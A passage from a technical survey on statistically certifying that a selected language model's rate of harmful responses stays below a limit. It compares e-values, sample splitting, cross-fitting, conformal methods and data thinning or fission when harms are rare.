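L is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and μ, between 0 and 1/(1 − α), sets the size of the bet. If the true risk is R, the average of this factor is 1 + μ(α − R), which is below 1 for every unsafe candidate. The gambler therefore loses money on average, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The developer can check the wealth after every response and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 20.

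The largest possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 after each harmless response and reduces it to zero after a harmful one. The wealth reaches 20 after 299 harmless responses, the same number the exact test requires with no failures. With a smaller bet, certification is still possible after some failures. At μ = 0.81, a harmless response multiplies the wealth by about 1.008 and a harmful one by 0.2, so one failure cancels the gains from about 200 harmless responses. Certification then requires 373 prompts with no failures, 574 with one, 775 with two and 976 with three.

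With this bet, a single model with a risk of 0.2% is certified within 1,000 prompts 90% of the time. The exact test would certify it 95% of the time but would use all 1,000 prompts, whereas the bet uses about 570 on average. If the wealth is still below 20 after 1,000 prompts, the developer can continue testing with new ones.

For 8 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the target to 160. The same bet can then reach the target within 1,000 prompts only if the model fails at most once, so the model passes 52% of the time instead of 68%. E-values are therefore a poor choice when the developer will never have more than those 1,000 prompts. They make more sense when each label is expensive and the developer can get more if needed.

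*Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) uses e-values to decide which candidates to test with the available labels. In each round, the method usually tests the uncertified candidate with the highest e-value, but occasionally tests a random one in case an early favourite was just lucky. It stops when enough candidates have passed or the labels run out. In one experiment, the goal was to find instructions that would keep a small language model's error rate below 20%. The adaptive method found half of the reliable instructions within 1,000 rounds, while testing candidates at random found fewer than 10%.

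Candidates tested in the same round can share a prompt, but each new round needs a fresh one. Otherwise, the developer could see that one model failed on a prompt and then decide which other models should answer it. Because the models tend to fail on the same prompts, this decision could spare an unsafe model the prompts it is most likely to fail. The developer can avoid this problem by giving each new prompt to every candidate still under test and never reusing a prompt in a later round.

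Syed and Yasaei point out that adaptive testing saves nothing when a fixed sample already has labels for every candidate. In the running example, it would reduce the number of responses experts read, but not the number of prompts. Experts can reduce their reading more simply by stopping at a candidate's third harmful response. The exact test on 1,000 prompts allows only two, so the candidate has already failed, and the test remains valid. If one model has a risk of 0.2% and the other seven have a risk of 2%, experts would read about 1,900 responses on average instead of 8,000. If the seven are just over the limit, experts would read about 3,000.

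### Correcting automated labels with human ones

A language model can label far more responses than experts can, but its mistakes would carry over into the certificate. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct for them. The developer has an automated judge label a large number of responses, and has experts label some of another batch that the judge has also labelled. The estimated risk is:

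(average judge label on the large set) + (average of human label minus judge label on the small set)

The second term removes the judge's bias on average, whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. If the large set is big enough, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels, and the amount depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree.

For rare harms, the saving in human labels depends mostly on how often the judge flags harmless responses. Suppose exactly 1% of a model's responses are harmful, which is the limit, and the judge misses one in five of them. If the judge also flags 0.2% of harmless responses, it disagrees with the experts on about 0.4% of all responses. The variance is then about 60% lower than with human labels alone, so the developer needs about 60% fewer human labels for the same precision. If the judge instead flags 2% of harmless responses,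 the disagreement rises to about 2.2%, and the corrected estimate needs more than twice as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the judge. The judge in Alt's robot benchmark disagreed with the human labels on 2 of 50 answers, or 4%. A judge with that disagreement rate would be useful for many purposes but would make this certificate harder to get.

Farzaneh and Simeone's R-AutoEval+ method protects against a poor judge. It multiplies the judge's labels by a reliance factor, where zero means using only human labels. It tries several factors at once and shifts weight towards those that have worked best so far. In theory, it needs no more human labels than the better of two simpler methods, one using only human labels and the other relying fully on the judge. The reduction in human labels could still be small for rare harms, because even a good judge helps only if it is wrong less often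 than the harm occurs.

### Fixing the list in advance

All these methods require the developer to fix the list of candidates without looking at the certification data. As with sample splitting, a new version written to avoid the failures in those data needs to be tested on fresh prompts, because testing it on the old ones is not enough, even at δ/9. Versions that the developer tried on the certification data and then abandoned still count as candidates.

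*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is an example of counting candidates carefully. The task was deciding which of an image classifier's predictions to accept, with a 5% limit on errors among the accepted ones. Gogulapati compared 5 confidence scores, with up to 21 thresholds each, at 3 sample sizes, and corrected for all 315 combinations. Gogulapati took the thresholds from separate images. After this correction, even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 images to pass. With 250 labelled images, no threshold passed for two of the five scores. With 1,000, the entropy score accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of those were wrong.

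A 1% limit is much stricter. On 1,000 prompts, a candidate from a list of 315 could pass only with no harmful responses, and if the list had more than 1,158 candidates, even that would not be enough. A continuous setting, such as a threshold or a sampling temperature, has infinitely many possible values, and an automated prompt search can generate thousands of versions. With that many candidates, the developer needs either separate selection data to cut the list to a handful or a reliable order in which to test them.

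## Cross-fitting

A 500/500 split uses each prompt either to choose a model or to test one, but not both. Cross-fitting is meant to make fuller use of the prompts by rotating these roles. The developer divides the prompts into parts, called folds, then for each fold chooses or trains a model on the other folds and tests it on the one left out. Every prompt is used for both purposes, but no model is tested on a prompt that helped to produce it.

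Cross-validation rotates the data in the same way as cross-fitting, but it averages the test scores to estimate how well a training method works. The developer usually then retrains on all the data. Cross-fitting tests each example exactly once, whereas repeated splitting reshuffles the examples each time, so its test sets overlap.

### Which model the results describe

If a developer trains one model on each half of the data and tests it on the other half, each test evaluates a different model. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (Fava, 2026) defines the procedure's target as the average of the two models' true performance, which is also the performance of a system that picks one of the two at random. This average can be below the risk limit even when one model is above it, as when risks of 0.2% and 1.6% average 0.9%. The developer could release the random mixture, but the average doesn't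 justify releasing either model alone.

Most developers would instead retrain on all 1,000 examples, so the model they release hasn't been tested on any prompt. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that this matters even for ordinary linear regression. There, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other data sets from the same population. For fixed input features, the estimate is statistically independent of the final model's own error, so it can't show whether this particular training run went well or badly.

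*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes evaluating a training algorithm from evaluating one model it produces, which people often treat as the same problem. Evaluating the model is easy with held-out data. But Luo and Barber proved that no test that treats the algorithm as a black box can have much power to evaluate it unless there are many times more examples than the algorithm trains on. Cross-validation is designed to evaluate the algorithm, although a certificate only requires evaluating the model.

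The same problem arises in medical trials when an algorithm sorts patients by how much they are likely to benefit. Each fold produces a different sorting, so *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) redefines the effect as an average over all possible training sets. This average may suit a researcher studying the sorting method, but a developer has to release one particular model.

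Rotation also makes the folds' results depend on each other, because each example trains one model and tests another. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this dependence. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Fava compared models on 1,000 or 2,000 observations and found that nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 85.5% to 92.8% of the time. Estimating the correlation between folds raised coverage to between 94.2% and 95.8%. The theory behind that correction holds only for large samples, and the simulations had continuous outcomes, so they offer little guidance on harms that occur once in 100 responses.

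### Rotating two halves

The retraining problem does not arise in the running example because the 8 candidates are finished models. If both halves lead to the same candidate, both tests evaluate a single model that the developer can release.

The developer cannot validly pool the tests and apply the usual rule for 1,000 prompts, which allows four harmful responses, even though each prompt has tested a candidate chosen without using that prompt. If all 8 candidates are at the limit and their errors are independent, the halves agree 12.5% of the time, and the candidate they agree on then passes the pooled test 58% of the time. The procedure therefore certifies an unsafe model 7.2% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

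The pooled test fails because a candidate chosen on both halves was chosen for doing well on each, so both test results are already likely to be good. For the same reason, agreement between the halves is weaker reassurance than it seems. Suppose the developer chooses on the first half and tests on the second. An unsafe model can pass only by doing unusually well on the second half, so the developer would probably have chosen it on that half too. With 8 candidates at the limit, the halves agree in 87% of false certifications.

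The developer can still use both tests by dividing the failure probability between them. Each test is valid for the candidate chosen on the other half, and the union bound holds even though the tests are dependent. At 2.5% each, however, the developer can allow no harmful responses in either test of 500 prompts. Dividing the 5% unevenly is better. A model at the limit gives at most one harmful response to 500 prompts 3.98% of the time and none 0.66% of the time, so the developer can allow one in the first test and none in the second, for a total of 4.6%.

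The table shows how often a safe model with a risk of 0.2% receives a certificate when the other seven candidates are unsafe, as in the previous sections.

| Procedure | Others at 2% | Others just over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Choose with 500 prompts, test on 500 | 73% | 58% |
| Rotate the halves, allow no harmful responses in either test | 59% | 45% |
| Rotate the halves, allow one in the first test and none in the second | 82% | 63% |

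With uneven allowances, the second test is a fallback if the first fails. The results are close to those for a shortlist of two candidates, which succeeds 81% and 67% of the time. But experts judge only 3,680 responses for the shortlist, compared with up to 8,000 if the developer needs the second rotation. The developer must fix both allowances and the order of the tests before seeing any results.

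### Why evidence can be averaged but not multiplied

The problem with pooling can be stated more precisely using e-values, which measure the evidence in the previous section's betting test. With the largest possible bet, a candidate has an e-value of 152 if it answers all 500 prompts in the test half harmlessly, and zero otherwise. A model at the limit does this 0.66% of the time, so its average e-value is 1.

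For a candidate fixed in advance, the developer can multiply the e-values from the two halves. They are independent, so the average of the product is still at most 1, and perfect scores on both halves give a product of about 23,000. When each half chooses the candidate that the other half tests, the e-values are no longer independent. With 8 candidates at the limit, the average of the product is 7.6. This is close to 8 because each candidate has a separate chance of a perfect score on both halves, and rotation will usually select the one that gets it.

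Averaging avoids this problem. Whatever the relationship between two e-values, e₁ and e₂:

E[(e₁ + e₂)/2] = E[e₁]/2 + E[e₂]/2 ≤ 1

By Markov's inequality, the average then reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. If the halves choose different candidates, each of the two gets half the e-value from its own test. Choosing among 8 candidates needs no further correction, because the e-values assigned to unsafe candidates still sum to at most 1 in expectation.

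The drawback of averaging is that two perfect halves give 152 instead of 23,000. The developer has examined 1,000 test results but has only as much evidence as 500 can provide. A better general rule is unlikely to exist, since *E-values* (2019) shows that the arithmetic mean is essentially the best way to combine e-values symmetrically when nothing is known about their dependence.

A less extreme e-value makes better use of the halves. Suppose it equals 40 after no harmful responses, 20 after one and zero after more. Its average for a model at the limit is 0.93, so it is valid. Averaging it over the two halves certifies the safe model 73% of the time when the other models' rates of harmful responses are 2%, and 55% when they are just over 1%. A single 500/500 split certifies it about as often, so averaging adds no power here, but it makes the result depend less on which half is used for choosing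 and which for certifying.

*Universal Inference* (2019) uses such averages to build valid tests for many kinds of statistical model. It also warns against trying several ways of averaging and keeping the most favourable one, because that is another form of selection.

### Repeating the split many times

A developer who reshuffles the prompts until a model passes breaks the guarantee, as the section on sample splitting showed. But with only one split, the result depends heavily on how the prompts happen to be divided. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008) calls this a "p-value lottery" and proposes making many random splits, computing a p-value from each, and using twice their median as the overall p-value. A candidate not chosen in a given split gets a p-value of 1 for that split.

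The factor of two comes from Markov's inequality. An unsafe candidate's p-value is at or below 2.5% in at most 2.5% of splits on average, so the chance that this happens in at least half of the splits is at most 2.5% / 50%, or 5%. The argument uses only averages, so it holds even though the splits share the same data and are far from independent. The argument for e-values is the same, with each split given an e-value of 40 if its test passes at 2.5% and zero if it doesn't.

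Suppose the developer makes many 280/720 splits and the same candidate wins the selection every time. At the 2.5% level, the test on 720 prompts allows two harmful responses. If the candidate gives three harmful responses to the full 1,000 prompts, at most two of them fall in the test part in 63% of splits, so the candidate passes overall. If it gives four, this happens in only 31% of splits, and the candidate fails. A candidate with a risk of 0.2% gives three or fewer harmful responses, and so passes, 86% of the time. The same candidate would pass a single 280/720 split at the full 5% level 82% of the time. If it had been fixed in advance, it would pass a 5% test on all 1,000 prompts 95% of the time. Repetition therefore recovers about a third of the power lost to splitting, and less if rivals win some of the selections.

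The developer can also use a percentile other than the median. For example, they could require a quarter of the splits to pass and multiply the 25th percentile by four. Choosing the most favourable percentile after seeing the results requires a further correction. If the search goes down to the 5th percentile, that correction is a factor of about 4, on top of the multiplier for the percentile itself.

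JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.auditing.MultiSplit*, a tool for checking how much a model reveals about its training data, uses the twice-the-median rule. It splits the data 100 times by default. For each split, it chooses a threshold with half of the data and uses the rest to compute a bound at half the stated significance level. It then reports the median of the bounds.

A developer doesn't have to fix the number of splits in advance if the stopping rule is designed for it. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) gives an algorithm that adds splits one at a time and proves that tests based on either p-values or e-values stay valid. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gains some statistical power by using the interchangeability of random splits. These methods make a result easier to reproduce, but reusing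 1,000 prompts is still not equivalent to collecting 1,000 new ones.

### Cross-conformal methods and their weaker guarantees

A developer who has to train a model as well as test it can solve the retraining problem by keeping all the fold models and using them together. Several methods based on conformal prediction do this. A conformal method returns a set of possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses, that is large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. The risk here is the rate at which the set misses the correct answer, and α is the limit on that rate.

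Split conformal prediction trains a model on one part of the data and uses the rest to decide how large the prediction sets must be. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) introduced the jackknife+, which trains one model for each example, leaving that example out, and combines the models' predictions. CV+ does the same but leaves out one fold at a time, using K folds of m examples each. The guarantees below come from *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022).

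| Method | Limit on the average risk | Limit on the risk with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, n held-out examples | α | α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) |
| CV+, K folds of m examples | 2α + √(2 / Km) | 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ) / m) |
| Jackknife+ | 2α | none without further assumptions |

Only the last column resembles a certificate. The middle column averages over all the data sets the developer might have drawn, so good data sets can make up for terrible ones. Bian and Barber proved that, with an unfavourable algorithm, the jackknife+ can miss almost every correct answer on a fraction of data sets close to α. In practice its average risk is usually close to α rather than 2α, and it has a better guarantee when the algorithm is stable, but the developer would have to justify assuming stability.

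The CV+ bound is too loose to be useful in the running example. With five folds of 200 examples, α at 1% and δ at 5%, it is 2% plus 21 percentage points. Reducing the second term to one point would take about 92,000 examples per fold.

Cross-fitting with e-values again preserves validity, while cross-fitting with p-values loses the standard guarantee. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) found that adding folds kept improving the p-value version's predictions, but the e-value version worked best with an intermediate number of folds.

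In *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to other kinds of loss, such as the share of correct labels that a set leaves out. Their method adds an imaginary fold in which every example has the worst possible loss, then picks the smallest sets whose average loss across all folds is within the limit. In simulations, it kept the average risk within a 10% limit and gave smaller sets than a single split, especially when data were scarce. They found that 20 folds gave a good balance between set size and computation.

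If the worst loss is 1, the imaginary fold alone adds 1/(K + 1) to the average, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 folds and as many training runs. The guarantee also covers only the average risk. With one fold for each of the 1,000 prompts, the method could accept a setting with nine harmful responses, but a fixed model with a true risk of exactly 1% would give nine or fewer 46% of the time. Certifying the limit with a 5% failure probability through Markov's inequality would require an average risk of at most 0.05%, and therefore at least 1,999 folds, which is more than the number of prompts.

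### Estimating auxiliary quantities

Cross-fitting works much better when the fold models are used only to measure something else. Suppose the developer has records from an experiment that sent each prompt to one of the 8 candidates at random, and experts labelled only the response the user received. The developer wants to know the harm rate of a policy, which could be a single candidate or a rule that sends different prompts to different candidates.

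The doubly robust estimate combines a prediction with a correction:

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ π(k, Xᵢ) × [ μ̂(k, Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = k} × (Lᵢ − μ̂(k, Xᵢ)) / e(k, Xᵢ) ]

Here Xᵢ is the prompt, Aᵢ is the candidate that answered it, and Lᵢ is 1 if the response was harmful. The policy sends the prompt to candidate k with probability π(k, Xᵢ), while the experiment did so with probability e(k, Xᵢ). The auxiliary model μ̂ predicts the chance that candidate k's response would be harmful. Cross-fitting means that the prediction for each prompt comes from a model trained on the other folds.

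If the developer knows the probabilities e, the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. The correction is applied to candidate k with probability e and divided by e, so on average it adds exactly the difference between the true harm rate and the prediction. This would fail if μ̂ were trained on the same labels, because the correction would be zero for a model that had memorised them. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is also right on average if the predictions are correct and the probabilities are wrong.

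Nor does it matter that each fold trains a different μ̂, since every fold estimates the harm rate of the same policy. Errors in μ̂ only add variance. For a single candidate whose true harm rate on a prompt is μ, the extra variance per prompt is the average of:

((1 − e) / e) × (μ − μ̂)²

In the example, e is 1/8. For a candidate with a risk of 1%, the standard error from 1,000 prompts is 0.89 percentage points if μ̂ always predicts zero. If all the harm comes from 2% of prompts, each of which draws a harmful response half the time, a μ̂ that correctly predicts these rates reduces the standard error to 0.67 points. If harm is equally likely on every prompt, even perfect predictions make almost no difference. Labelling this candidate's response to every prompt would give a standard error of 0.31 points, so random assignment requires fewer labels but is a poor basis for a 1% certificate.

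The average is exact, but the usual confidence bound around it is approximate. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing policies covered in a later section, offers two kinds of bound. The finite-sample version leaves out the predictions and uses the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any sample size. The doubly robust version is more powerful but assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, so its failure probability approaches the stated level only as the sample grows. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) also gives up a finite-sample guarantee under sample splitting for more power under cross-fitting. With about 125 labelled responses per candidate and a harm rate of one in 100, a developer would often see no harmful responses or only one, and a bell curve is then a bad approximation.

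### Cross-fitting inside the selection data

A developer can also cross-fit within the selection data and leave the certification data untouched. For example, they could compare several ways of training a filter by cross-validation on 372 prompts, retrain the best one on all 372, and test the result on the other 628. The exact test then applies to the same model the developer releases, and any mistake in the cross-validation can only reduce the test's power.

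Cross-fitting may not improve the choice. Priye and colleagues used one half of their planning data to build possible groupings of users or tools, and the other half to choose among them. They then tried choosing with a five-fold cross-fit of all the planning data. Across their simulations, the median change in the amount of traffic certified was zero and the mean change was slightly negative. They attribute this to reusing examples that had helped build the groupings, which made some groupings look better than they were.

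That experiment kept the groupings fixed, so it did not test a stricter form of cross-fitting that rebuilds them for each fold. But rebuilding would produce different groupings in each fold, and the developer would again have to decide which set the scores apply to.

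## Data fission and data thinning

Sample splitting and cross-fitting assign whole labelled examples to choosing a model or certifying it. A developer can also split each observation into two pieces by adding random noise of a known kind, then choose a candidate with one piece and certify it with the other. In data thinning, the two pieces are independent, so the certification test works as it would on fresh data. In data fission, the pieces may depend on each other, but in a known way that the test can account for. Both methods work well in some regression problems but offer little when the labels are pass/fail and harm is rare.

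### Dividing a normal observation

The simplest case is one observation X from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². X could be a candidate's average harm score over many prompts. The developer draws a random number Z, independent of X, from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ². The developer then picks a positive number τ and computes two pieces:

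Selection piece: U = X + τZ

Certification piece: V = X − Z/τ

Both pieces have mean μ, so each is an unbiased measurement of the candidate's true score. Their covariance is:

Cov(U, V) = Var(X) − Var(Z) = σ² − σ² = 0

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so a candidate chosen because luck lowered its U has no advantage in V. The division also loses no information, because X can be recovered as (U + τ²V) / (1 + τ²).

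Suppose a candidate's average harm score is 6 on a scale from 0 to 100, σ is 1 and the limit is 10. With τ = 2 and a draw of Z = −0.6, the selection piece is 4.8 and the certification piece is 6.3. The standard error of V is σ√(1 + 1/τ²), or 1.12, so the 95% upper bound is 6.3 + 1.645 × 1.12 = 8.1. This is below the limit, so the candidate receives a certificate if the developer chooses it.

The number τ does the same job as the split ratio. Fisher information measures how precisely data can locate an unknown parameter, and for a normal mean it is 1 divided by the variance. The information in X divides exactly between the pieces:

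1/σ² = 1/(σ²(1 + τ²)) + τ²/(σ²(1 + τ²))

The first term is the information in U, so selection receives a share a = 1/(1 + τ²). With τ = 1, selection and certification each get half. With τ = 2, selection gets a fifth, as it would in a 200/800 split.

Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, studied this kind of randomised selection as an alternative to splitting, building on a proposal by Tian and Taylor. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Data fission*, extended the idea to many other distributions. They also point out that fission is no more precise on average than splitting when every example comes from the same distribution, because every example then carries the same amount of information.

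The 8 candidates' scores are correlated because they answer the same prompts, so the noise added to the scores must have the same correlations. If the developer adds independent noise to each score, one candidate's V will be correlated with the other candidates' U. With two candidates and positively correlated scores, choosing the lower U then makes the chosen candidate's V too high on average, which reduces power. Other selection rules could make V too low, which is the unsafe direction. Sample splitting avoids this problem because it uses different prompts for selection and certification.

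### Counts of harmful events

Suppose each candidate ran on live traffic for a week, and the developer knows only how many incident reports each one caused. Sample splitting can't help here. Neufeld and colleagues note, about a similar case with one measurement per candidate, that once the selection data include the winner's measurement, no data remain to test the winner.

If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate, the developer can thin it by assigning each report to the selection piece with probability a and otherwise to the certification piece. If the total has mean μ, the pieces are independent Poisson counts with means aμ and (1 − a)μ, and selection gets a fraction a of the information.

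The pieces are independent only if the total is Poisson. Incident reports often cluster, for example when one user files ten of them. The total then varies more than a Poisson count, so the pieces have a positive covariance, a(1 − a)(Var(X) − μ). A week with few incidents by chance would lower both counts, so an unsafe candidate chosen for its low first count would pass the test too easily. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, work out the exact dependence for the negative binomial, a common model of clustered counts. A valid test would have to use the conditional distribution of the second count given the first, which they describe as complicated.

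The number of harmful responses to a fixed set of prompts is a binomial count. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) lists the binomial among the distributions that can be thinned, provided that each piece has a whole number of trials. To divide 1,000 trials into pieces of 200 and 800, the developer randomly draws the number of harmful responses that go in the smaller piece, as if picking 200 trials blindly. If a candidate model gave four harmful responses, the smaller piece contains none of them 41% of the time.

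Shuffling the prompts and setting 200 aside gives exactly the same probabilities. Thinning a candidate's total therefore has the same power as a 200/800 split, and Dharamshi and colleagues show that sample splitting is a special case of thinning. Thinning the 8 totals separately would be worse than splitting, because a prompt could then count towards one candidate's selection piece and another's certification piece, and failures that the two candidates share would make those pieces dependent.

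### Why one pass/fail label cannot be thinned

Dharamshi and colleagues prove that thinning cannot divide each label. Such a division would have offered something new, because all 1,000 prompts could then have contributed to both choosing a model and certifying its safety.

They first show that any method of recombining the pieces must amount to adding two numbers, one computed from each piece. If both pieces are informative, each number can take at least a low and a high value. Because the pieces are independent, every combination can occur, so two low values, one low and one high, and two high values give three different sums. A label has only two possible values, so one of the numbers must be constant, and its piece contains no information about the risk.

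This obstacle disappears when there are at least two labels to divide, because a count from two trials can be 0, 1 or 2. Dharamshi and colleagues report that a similar argument rules out thinning a single label even when it has several categories, such as "harmless", "borderline" and "harmful".

### Flipping labels at random

A developer can still divide a label into two parts if the parts don't have to be independent. Leiner and colleagues propose randomly flipping each label with a known probability, so that a few harmless responses are labeled harmful and vice versa. The developer chooses a candidate using only these noisy labels, then tests it on the original labels, adjusting the test for the information already used to choose.

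Call a response "flagged" if its flipped label is "harmful". A flagged response is either harmful with an unflipped label, which has probability R(1 − p), or harmless with a flipped label, which has probability (1 − R)p. An unflagged response is either harmful and flipped, with probability Rp, or harmless and unflipped, with probability (1 − R)(1 − p). Dividing the first probability in each pair by the second gives the odds that the response is really harmful:

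Odds if flagged = R/(1 − R) × (1 − p)/p

Odds if not flagged = R/(1 − R) × p/(1 − p)

The first factor is the ordinary odds of harm, and the second is a known correction. For a model exactly at the limit, the developer can therefore calculate the probability of each possible number of harmful responses, given the number of flags. These probabilities give a p-value, and the candidate passes if the p-value is at most 5%.

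If p is near zero, the flags contain nearly all the information and leave almost none for certification. If p is 50%, the flags are pure noise, so all the information remains for certification, but the model is chosen at random.

The test must include the correction. Suppose all 8 candidates are at the limit, their errors are independent, and p is 1%. A developer who picks the candidate with the fewest flags and then applies the usual rule of allowing at most four harmful responses in 1,000 will certify an unsafe model 13% of the time.

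Neufeld and colleagues found the same mistake in an example by Leiner and colleagues. The example uses flipped labels to choose the variables for a model of a yes/no outcome, then runs standard tests on the original labels. In 2,000 simulated data sets where none of the 50 variables had an effect, those tests did not control the rate of false findings. Adding the correction to the model fixed this. In a second simulation with three real effects, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

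### Flipping labels when harm is rare

When the harm rate is near 1%, even a small flip probability creates more false flags than there are harmful responses. The table shows the average number of flags on 1,000 prompts for a safe model and a borderline one. It also shows how much of the information about the borderline model's risk goes to choosing a model and how much goes to certifying its safety.

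| Flip probability | Flags at 0.2% risk | Flags at 1% risk | Information for selection | Information for certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 11 | 91% | 9% |
| 1% | 12 | 20 | 49% | 51% |
| 5% | 52 | 59 | 14% | 86% |
| 20% | 201 | 206 | 2% | 98% |

If half of all responses were harmful, a flip probability of 20% would give selection 36% of the information. At a 1% harm rate, the same flip probability gives selection 2%, because about 200 false flags hide a difference of eight harmful responses. The information is divided evenly only when the flip probability is about equal to the harm rate.

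Suppose the developer uses a flip probability of 1%. A model at the limit with 12 flags would have about six harmful responses, and a candidate with 12 flags passes if it has at most two. With 20 flags, it passes with at most five. A candidate with a very good selection score, meaning four flags or fewer, cannot be certified even if it has no harmful responses, because an unsafe model with so few flags would often have none either.

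This is an extreme case of a general drawback of dependent pieces. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, if both methods give selection the same amount of information, independent pieces are at least as efficient for testing as dependent ones. For a Poisson count, one dependent method gives confidence intervals with infinite average width, because the first piece is sometimes zero and then leaves nothing to test.

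The next table shows how often flipping and an even split each certify the safe model. As in earlier sections, one candidate has a risk of 0.2% and the other seven are unsafe.

| Procedure | Others at 2% | Others just over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Choose with 500 prompts, test on 500 | 73% | 58% |
| Flip 1% of labels, use all 1,000 prompts for both jobs | 66% | 43% |

Flipping also requires more labelling, because experts must judge all 8,000 responses before the developer can flip the labels, compared with 4,500 for the split. If the candidates fail on the same prompts, another candidate's flags give extra information about the winner's labels, which the test above does not account for.

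A one-sided version, which Leiner and colleagues describe for binomial counts, suits rare harms better. The developer shows each harmful label to the selection stage with probability *a* and makes all other responses look harmless. The test uses only the responses that still look harmless. Among these, a model at the limit has a known rate of hidden harm, which is lower than the limit. When *a* is 50%, the test allows one hidden harmful response, and a model with a risk of 0.2% passes 74% of the time. A separate test on 500 prompts allows the same number of harmful responses and has the same pass rate.

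The two methods match because, when harm is rare, nearly all the information is in the few harmful responses, and both methods divide those at random. With several candidates, shared failures again cause a problem, because one candidate's revealed failure gives information about another's hidden label. The developer could avoid this by revealing every candidate's labels on the same prompts and no others, but this would be the same as sample splitting.

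### Where dividing observations helps

Adding noise has an advantage over splitting at random when some examples matter much more than others. A random split puts each influential example entirely in one part, while noise leaves some of its information in both. Rasines and Young prove that, in a linear model with normal errors and known variance, noise gives more precise estimates on average than a random split with the same ratio, unless every split would divide the information identically. Random splits do worse on average because an unlucky split widens a confidence interval by more than a lucky one narrows it.

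Leiner and colleagues tested an extreme case, a regression with 16 data points and 20 variables, in which one point had far more influence than the rest. Over 500 trials, splitting and fission both controlled their error rates, but fission found more of the real effects and gave narrower intervals. With larger samples and more evenly spread data, the two performed about equally well.

Rasines and Young simulated regressions with 200 observations and 10 real effects. When they used half the information to select among 1,000 variables, they found 49% as many real effects by splitting the data as by selecting with all of it, and 82% as many by adding noise. With 200 variables, the figures were 69% and 87%. In a smaller problem with 30 variables and a quarter of the information left for inference, adding noise gave confidence intervals 22% to 28% shorter than splitting did.

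These gains are weak evidence about choosing among 8 finished models. Losing half the observations badly degrades a regression with many variables, but it only makes a comparison of average harm rates noisier. The prompts in the running example are also independent draws from one population, which is the case where adding noise gives no gain in precision.

The method is more promising when the prompts are a fixed set that the developer can't treat as interchangeable. Dharamshi and colleagues give the example of data on the 50 US states, where splitting the data would limit the conclusions to states left out of the first stage. A safety suite might similarly have 40 scenarios, each covering a different hazard and each with a graded harm score. After a split, the developer would choose a model on 20 hazards and certify it on the other 20. If the scores are close to normal and their variances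 are known, adding noise to the scores lets both stages cover all 40. The certificate would then apply to the average score on those scenarios, not to the risk on the wider population of inputs.

For pass/fail labels on a fixed suite, a simpler option is to have the model answer each scenario many times, independently, and use some of the answers to each scenario for selection and the rest for certification. This is binomial thinning within each scenario, and both stages again cover every hazard.

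### Objections to adding noise

The proof that U and V are independent requires the noise to have the same variance as the data. If the true variance is σ² and the developer uses noise with variance v, the covariance between U and V is σ² − v. If the developer underestimates σ², U and V are positively correlated, so a candidate that was lucky in selection tends to be lucky again in certification.

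This is a serious problem for harm rates, because the variance depends on the unknown risk. Suppose a model's risk is at the 1% limit, but the developer assumes the variance for a risk of 0.2%, perhaps because the model gave only two harmful responses. With τ = 1, the two pieces then have a correlation of 0.66.

Rasines and Young prove that, under certain conditions, the method still works in large samples with an estimated variance and non-normal errors, but they say its main limitation is that it needs a good variance estimate. Neufeld and colleagues reply that people most need to divide single observations when they have very few, which is when the estimate is worst and the large-sample argument is least likely to apply. In *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance*, Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) prove that nobody can divide a single set of correlated normal measurements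 into informative independent pieces without knowing their covariance. A developer with only one average score per candidate, and no record of how the scores vary together, could not divide them this way. A developer with the scores on each of 1,000 prompts could estimate the covariance, but could also split the prompts instead.

*Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) is more optimistic about data that aren't normal, and suggests that adding normal noise may be fairly robust if the sample is large enough. A sample of 1,000 prompts may well be enough for graded scores, but a normal approximation is less reliable for rare pass/fail harms, as with Student's t.

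The result also depends on the noise, so two developers with the same data may choose different models. Random splits have the same weakness, often to a greater degree. When Rasines and Young repeatedly divided the same data sets in half, one selection method picked a variable with a strong effect in 77% of random splits and 98% of noise draws. But a developer who keeps drawing new noise until a model passes breaks the guarantee, just as one who keeps reshuffling prompts does. Leiner and colleagues consider it difficult to combine several draws. The twice-the-median rule from the section on cross-fitting would still be valid, though it reduces power.

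Finally, the developer must fix the amount of noise before looking at the certification piece. Choosing this amount is another form of the split-ratio problem. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026), which adapts thinning and fission to cases where only the p-values are available, leaves open how much noise is best.

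## Testing conditionally on the selection

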